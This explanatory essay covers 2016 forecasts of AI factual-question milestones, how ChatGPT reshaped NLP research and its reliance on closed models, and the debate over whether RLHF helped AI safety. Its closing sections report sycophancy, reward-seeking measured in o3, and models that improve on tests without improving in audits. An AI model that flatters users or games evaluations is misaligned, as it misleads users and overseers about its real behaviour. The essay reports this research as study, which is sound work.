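The difficulty of measurement also affects forecasts made before any of these models existed. In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. They published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Three of the milestones concerned factual questions, and the table shows how long the researchers thought it would take to have an even chance of reaching each:

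| Milestone | Example | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any easily searchable factual question better than an expert with web access | How many species of lizard live in Great Britain? | 7.2 years | 2023 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | Why do the lights dim when the microwave is on? | 9.8 years | 2026 |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite answer | Is the thylacine extinct? | 10 years | 2026 |

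ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and could attempt all three kinds of question, which counts in the researchers' favor. But it had no web access at launch and often made things up. Whether AI reached the first milestone on time depends on how one reads "any" and "better than an expert".

Under a loose reading, AI may have reached the second milestone as early as 2021, when people slightly preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators, mostly on open-ended questions. But the demonstrators were contractors rather than experts on each topic, and the judges were checking whether the quoted sources supported the answers. Under a strict reading, AI had not reached even the first milestone by late 2025, when the best model on the FACTS search test still got about one question in six wrong. However, that test's questions were chosen to be hard, and it has no expert score for comparison.

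No one seems to have run the contest that the wording describes, with experts and a model answering the same questions and a judge who knows the answers. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, the same research group was still asking about these milestones in a survey of 2,778 researchers. A contest alone would not settle the third milestone, because questions such as whether the thylacine is extinct have no answer key. The result would depend on who judged the answers and what they counted as good.

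## What did it do to the research fields that produced it?

Assistants grew out of two research communities. Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, supplied many of the tasks, datasets and tests. AI alignment researchers did much of the early work on RLHF. When assistants succeeded, many NLP researchers dropped their projects and came to depend on commercial models they could not inspect. Alignment researchers began to argue about whether RLHF had made AI safer or had mainly made it easier to sell.

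### Two shocks in NLP

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of the field. Several of them found GPT-3 in 2020 the deeper shock. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions to show colleagues that it had only memorized its answers, but had to admit that it was more than a "party trick".

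Other researchers were unconvinced or hostile. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language could not learn its meaning, just as an octopus that intercepted people's messages would never understand life on land. Many researchers also disapproved of papers about GPT-3, because OpenAI charged for access and did not release the model's code. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen dropped an idea for a new benchmark because testing GPT-3 seemed to be "product testing for free".

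ChatGPT made it much harder for NLP researchers to carry on as before. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, recalls many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappearing in a day. A week after the launch, people at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, were asking whether it would be the last. R. Thomas McCoy of Yale says a rival's work often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

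Employers changed their plans too. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Days after the launch, her manager told her that the company had fired some of its research team and that the rest would have to work on either pretraining or post-training.

Callison-Burch said GPT-3 had prepared him for ChatGPT. The interviews suggest that GPT-3 changed the minds of people who tried it, while ChatGPT forced the whole field to respond, including people who had ignored GPT-3 or objected to studying it. This fits the modest technical difference between ChatGPT and the models just before it.

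The field also became famous. Bender counted only five workdays without media contact between January and June. Callison-Burch testified before Congress, and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who had hardly ever spoken to a journalist, appeared on *60 Minutes*. Pavlick says that researchers now often choose paper titles that will appeal to journalists and Silicon Valley enthusiasts. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, finds it confusing to have a scientific discussion with people who own part of a company that may be worth $50 billion.

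### What the papers show

Interviews are good evidence of how researchers experienced these years, but not of how many changed direction. In Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025), the writer of the Quanta piece says he wanted "the personal stuff" rather than results and findings. The interviewees were also recalling events from up to eight years earlier, and an oral history may favor the most dramatic memories because they make the best reading.

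Publication counts can help check how the research fields changed. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used software to label the topics of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences, including ACL, the main NLP conference.

| Accepted papers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All five conferences | 8,733 | 19,800 |
| Those with "language model" in a keyword | Under 340 | 3,720 |
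| ACL only | 1,651 | 4,547 |
| Those labelled "large language models" | 5 | 447 |

The last row exaggerates the change because the phrase "large language model" was new. Quanta had published an article about BERT, Google's influential 2018 language model, without using the phrase. The broader keyword is a fairer measure, and its share of all papers rose from less than 4% to about 19%. No comparable jump followed GPT-3, so the timing supports the view that ChatGPT reorganized the field.

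Some researchers evidently kept working on at least one older topic, neural machine translation, while most of ACL's growth went elsewhere. ACL papers on the topic peaked at 64 in 2019, and their number has been roughly flat since 2022. The conference nearly tripled in size over that period, so translation's share of it fell by almost two-thirds.

Much of the new work consisted of writing prompts for existing models and testing the results. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, when many were seeing the change firsthand. Interviewees described a cycle in which a new method appears and researchers rush to apply it to every task they can. When the easy results run out, researchers study the method's flaws and look for alternatives, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.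 Most interviewees saw the many prompting papers, which one called "ChatGPT for X", as low-status work from the first part of the cycle.

Gururaja and colleagues found that NLP researchers had already concentrated on one model, BERT, before ChatGPT. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited the BERT paper. Only two other papers had ever reached 20% in a single year. But researchers could download BERT and run it themselves, which they could not do with ChatGPT.

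The choice of interviewees could affect these conclusions. Everyone in the sample had published at least three papers in the field, and most worked in North America. The sample leaves out people who gave up early or never got started, who may have been hit hardest. One doctoral student told Quanta that nobody he knew had quit, but that some were "quiet quitting". Neither set of interviews can show how common this was.

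### Science on someone else's product

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of the field's dependence on companies, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They had a language model list every model used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, and found it 94.6% accurate when they checked 100 papers by hand. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model (one available only through the company's service) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Across the whole collection, OpenAI models appeared in 95% of the papers that used these companies' closed models.

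Companies regularly withdraw old models. By June 2026, about a third of the papers using closed models had relied on at least one version that had since been withdrawn, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from the three companies had been withdrawn. Only 14% of mentions gave a precise version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o", so it is often hard to tell exactly which model produced a result.

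The figures include every paper that used a closed model, whether GPT-4 was its main subject or one of ten models in a comparison, so they don't measure how much each result depended on closed models. Dong and colleagues also consider it legitimate, and often necessary, to use the newest closed models when a researcher wants to study those models.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls closed models "generally unsuitable" for evaluating models, comparing them or studying how they work inside. One reason is that researchers cannot check a company's performance claims without knowing how it built and tested the model. McCoy told Quanta that to find out whether a model can reason through a problem, researchers need to know whether the answer was in its training data. Without that information, McCoy said, they had become more "LLM-ologists" than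 scientists.

### Was it a paradigm shift?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm shift" for a change in the basic methods and questions a science takes for granted. Potts told Quanta that you can recognize one when people stop asking questions they used to think important. His example was sentiment classification, or deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, which was once a central problem in NLP and is now peripheral. Linzen said that a few years earlier he would never have expected a model to do a task from a typed instruction.

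Rogers disagrees. Since at least 2013, researchers have trained models on large amounts of text in the hope that what the models learned would help with other tasks. In her view, the popularity of particular models has changed, but this principle has not. McCoy thinks linguists can now test some questions that used to be philosophical, but many researchers are still doing what they did ten years ago, making a dataset, running a neural network on it and seeing what happens.

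The evidence supports Rogers more on method than on how researchers work. Instruction tuning and RLHF both start from a pretrained model, as fine-tuned versions of BERT did. Models from the BERT era also remained the most-used type in papers published since 2023 from 14 of the 20 countries and regions that contributed most to NLP research, according to Dong and colleagues. But researchers in 2019 usually trained a system for one task, and by 2025 they could ask an existing model to do it. That makes many earlier projects unnecessary, even if the underlying principle is the same.

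#### A precedent from 2005

In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Cho and colleagues argue that NLP had survived a very similar crisis before. In 2005, Franz Och of Google showed an audience of translation researchers that his system kept improving as he added more text. The largest version used over a trillion words and more than a thousand processors, and it beat everything the audience had built. One of the paper's authors was there, and recalls that professors feared for their grant applications and students for their dissertations.

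Google's lead did not last, partly because of how such systems improve. Each doubling of the training text added about the same amount to the score:

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_2(\text{words})$$

If each doubling of the text adds half a point ($b = 0.5$), gaining five points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much text. Gaining another five means multiplying the text by about a thousand again. Further gains soon became too expensive for large companies, while cheaper hardware and better software helped everyone else catch up. In 2013 an academic group with modest equipment clearly won the annual contest for translation into English. Neural networks then replaced the whole approach within a few years.

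Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome was not inevitable and may not happen again. So far, the comparison holds better for using models than for building them, because many more institutions can now study large language models but very few can train a leading one. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly research institutions use each type of model with the Gini index, which is 0 if all have an equal share and close to 1 if a single institution accounts for all the use. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, nearly the same as for BERT-era models. For open models with more than 70 billion parameters, which need expensive hardware, it was still 0.90.

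### Building open models

Some researchers responded by building models that anyone could study. Beltagy compares these to the Large Hadron Collider, an expensive machine that physicists need to advance their field. Others worked out how to reproduce ChatGPT's post-training. Rajani says that she "basically wrote the recipe book" for doing this with open models, and that the work helped her raise money for a company.

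Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and run it, like Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study how it was made or reproduce it. In 2024 Ai2 released OLMo, an open-source language model, and its Tülu project releases the data and code for post-training. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a 2025 version released with every stage of its development, so that researchers can trace the model's behavior back to its training data.

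Dong and colleagues found open-weight models in 53.6% of NLP papers since 2023, slightly more than closed models, although many papers used both. Most of the open-weight models were small, with a median size of 8 billion parameters, so findings about them may not apply to the much larger systems that the public uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

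Fully open models are much rarer. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the complete recipe for its training data. Such details help researchers answer the questions this history raises. Yao and colleagues, for example, found out when sycophancy appears, but they needed versions of the same models from different stages of training to do it.

Ai2, one of the main builders of fully open models, had a difficult 2026. GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the departing researchers included Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led OLMo. The institute's main funder is now a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to costly work on leading models. Lambert, who worked on post-training, also left, and writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that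 the Olmo models had been influential though "far from the frontier in performance".

The institute still releases models, but its latest are small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for researchers with modest computers. A day later Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters that, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, was trained entirely in simulated search environments. Researchers can use models of this size to learn how training works, but not to see directly what the largest commercial models have learned.

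### Did RLHF help AI safety?

Some NLP researchers moved into alignment. Julian Michael, a doctoral student when BERT appeared, now runs a safety and alignment lab at the data company Scale AI. Sam Bowman left New York University for Anthropic. By then, alignment researchers were having their own argument about ChatGPT, because several of them had developed the training method behind it.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He had wanted to develop more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge questions too hard to judge alone. These methods also require a model to learn from a small number of expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical,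 so he set out to show it could work.

Christiano argues that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. People had long predicted that an AI system might learn to please its evaluators instead of doing what they wanted. With RLHF, researchers could produce real examples of this and study them. He also thinks that turning a theory into a working system teaches researchers which plans are practical.

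#### The argument about acceleration

Critics replied that RLHF had made language models much more profitable. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that this was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research.

When the two compared assumptions, they disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effects. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it, a share Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks, reasoning that much of the new money would go directly towards building artificial general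 intelligence. Both also worried about more companies joining the race, an effect that is harder to express in weeks.

They disagreed more about how much of this RLHF caused. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue. In his view, people were reacting to a stronger base model and a free, convenient website. The commenter doubted that examples alone could have kept the model from saying the kind of embarrassing things that had made earlier chatbots fail.

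Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to behave badly in public. The commenter took it as evidence for this view, believing that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, though that was another commenter's guess. Christiano's side could also answer that the chatbot repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, such as LaMDA, so Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly.

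Christiano also believed that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. The commenter objected that no other capabilities-focused company had its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The commenter overlooked DeepMind, which had used the method for GopherCite and Sparrow. But DeepMind's work was not fully independent of OpenAI's, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and worked on both systems.

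Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they sped up dangerous technology. Christiano answered that doing something earlier or differently can matter a great deal even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020.

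#### The argument about false comfort

Critics also worried that RLHF would hide problems without solving them. A model trained for human approval may learn to avoid only the faults people can see. Christiano agreed that some bad behavior looks fine, but replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak evaluators, and compare the results.

Some critics preferred base models with carefully written prompts. They argued that a base model's output stays close to what people really write, whereas RLHF pushes it towards whatever scores well, with less predictable results. Christiano said that most of the differences they pointed to came from supervised fine-tuning, and he saw no clear reason why predicting web text should be safer than predicting a good human response.

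#### What has happened since

Google and Microsoft both later hurried to release their own chatbots, which supports the critics' claim about a race. But no comparison has isolated how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, which is consistent with Christiano's claim that it did little for raw capability, though the critics' main complaint was that it made models easier to sell.

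Good test results can give false reassurance about how a model will behave. Most of OpenAI's tests looked fine before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on situations resembling a test, the models improved on that test but not in separate audits. Not all of their training was RLHF, so this looks like a weakness of post-training in general.

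Other research supports part of Christiano's defence. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is close to the failure alignment researchers had predicted. Yao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone can produce sycophancy, which suggests that avoiding RLHF would not have prevented it.

These experiments show that RLHF gave safety researchers something real to study, but not that what they learned was worth the faster competition. That depends on how much RLHF sped up the competition and whether the knowledge will help researchers control much more capable systems, and neither is known.
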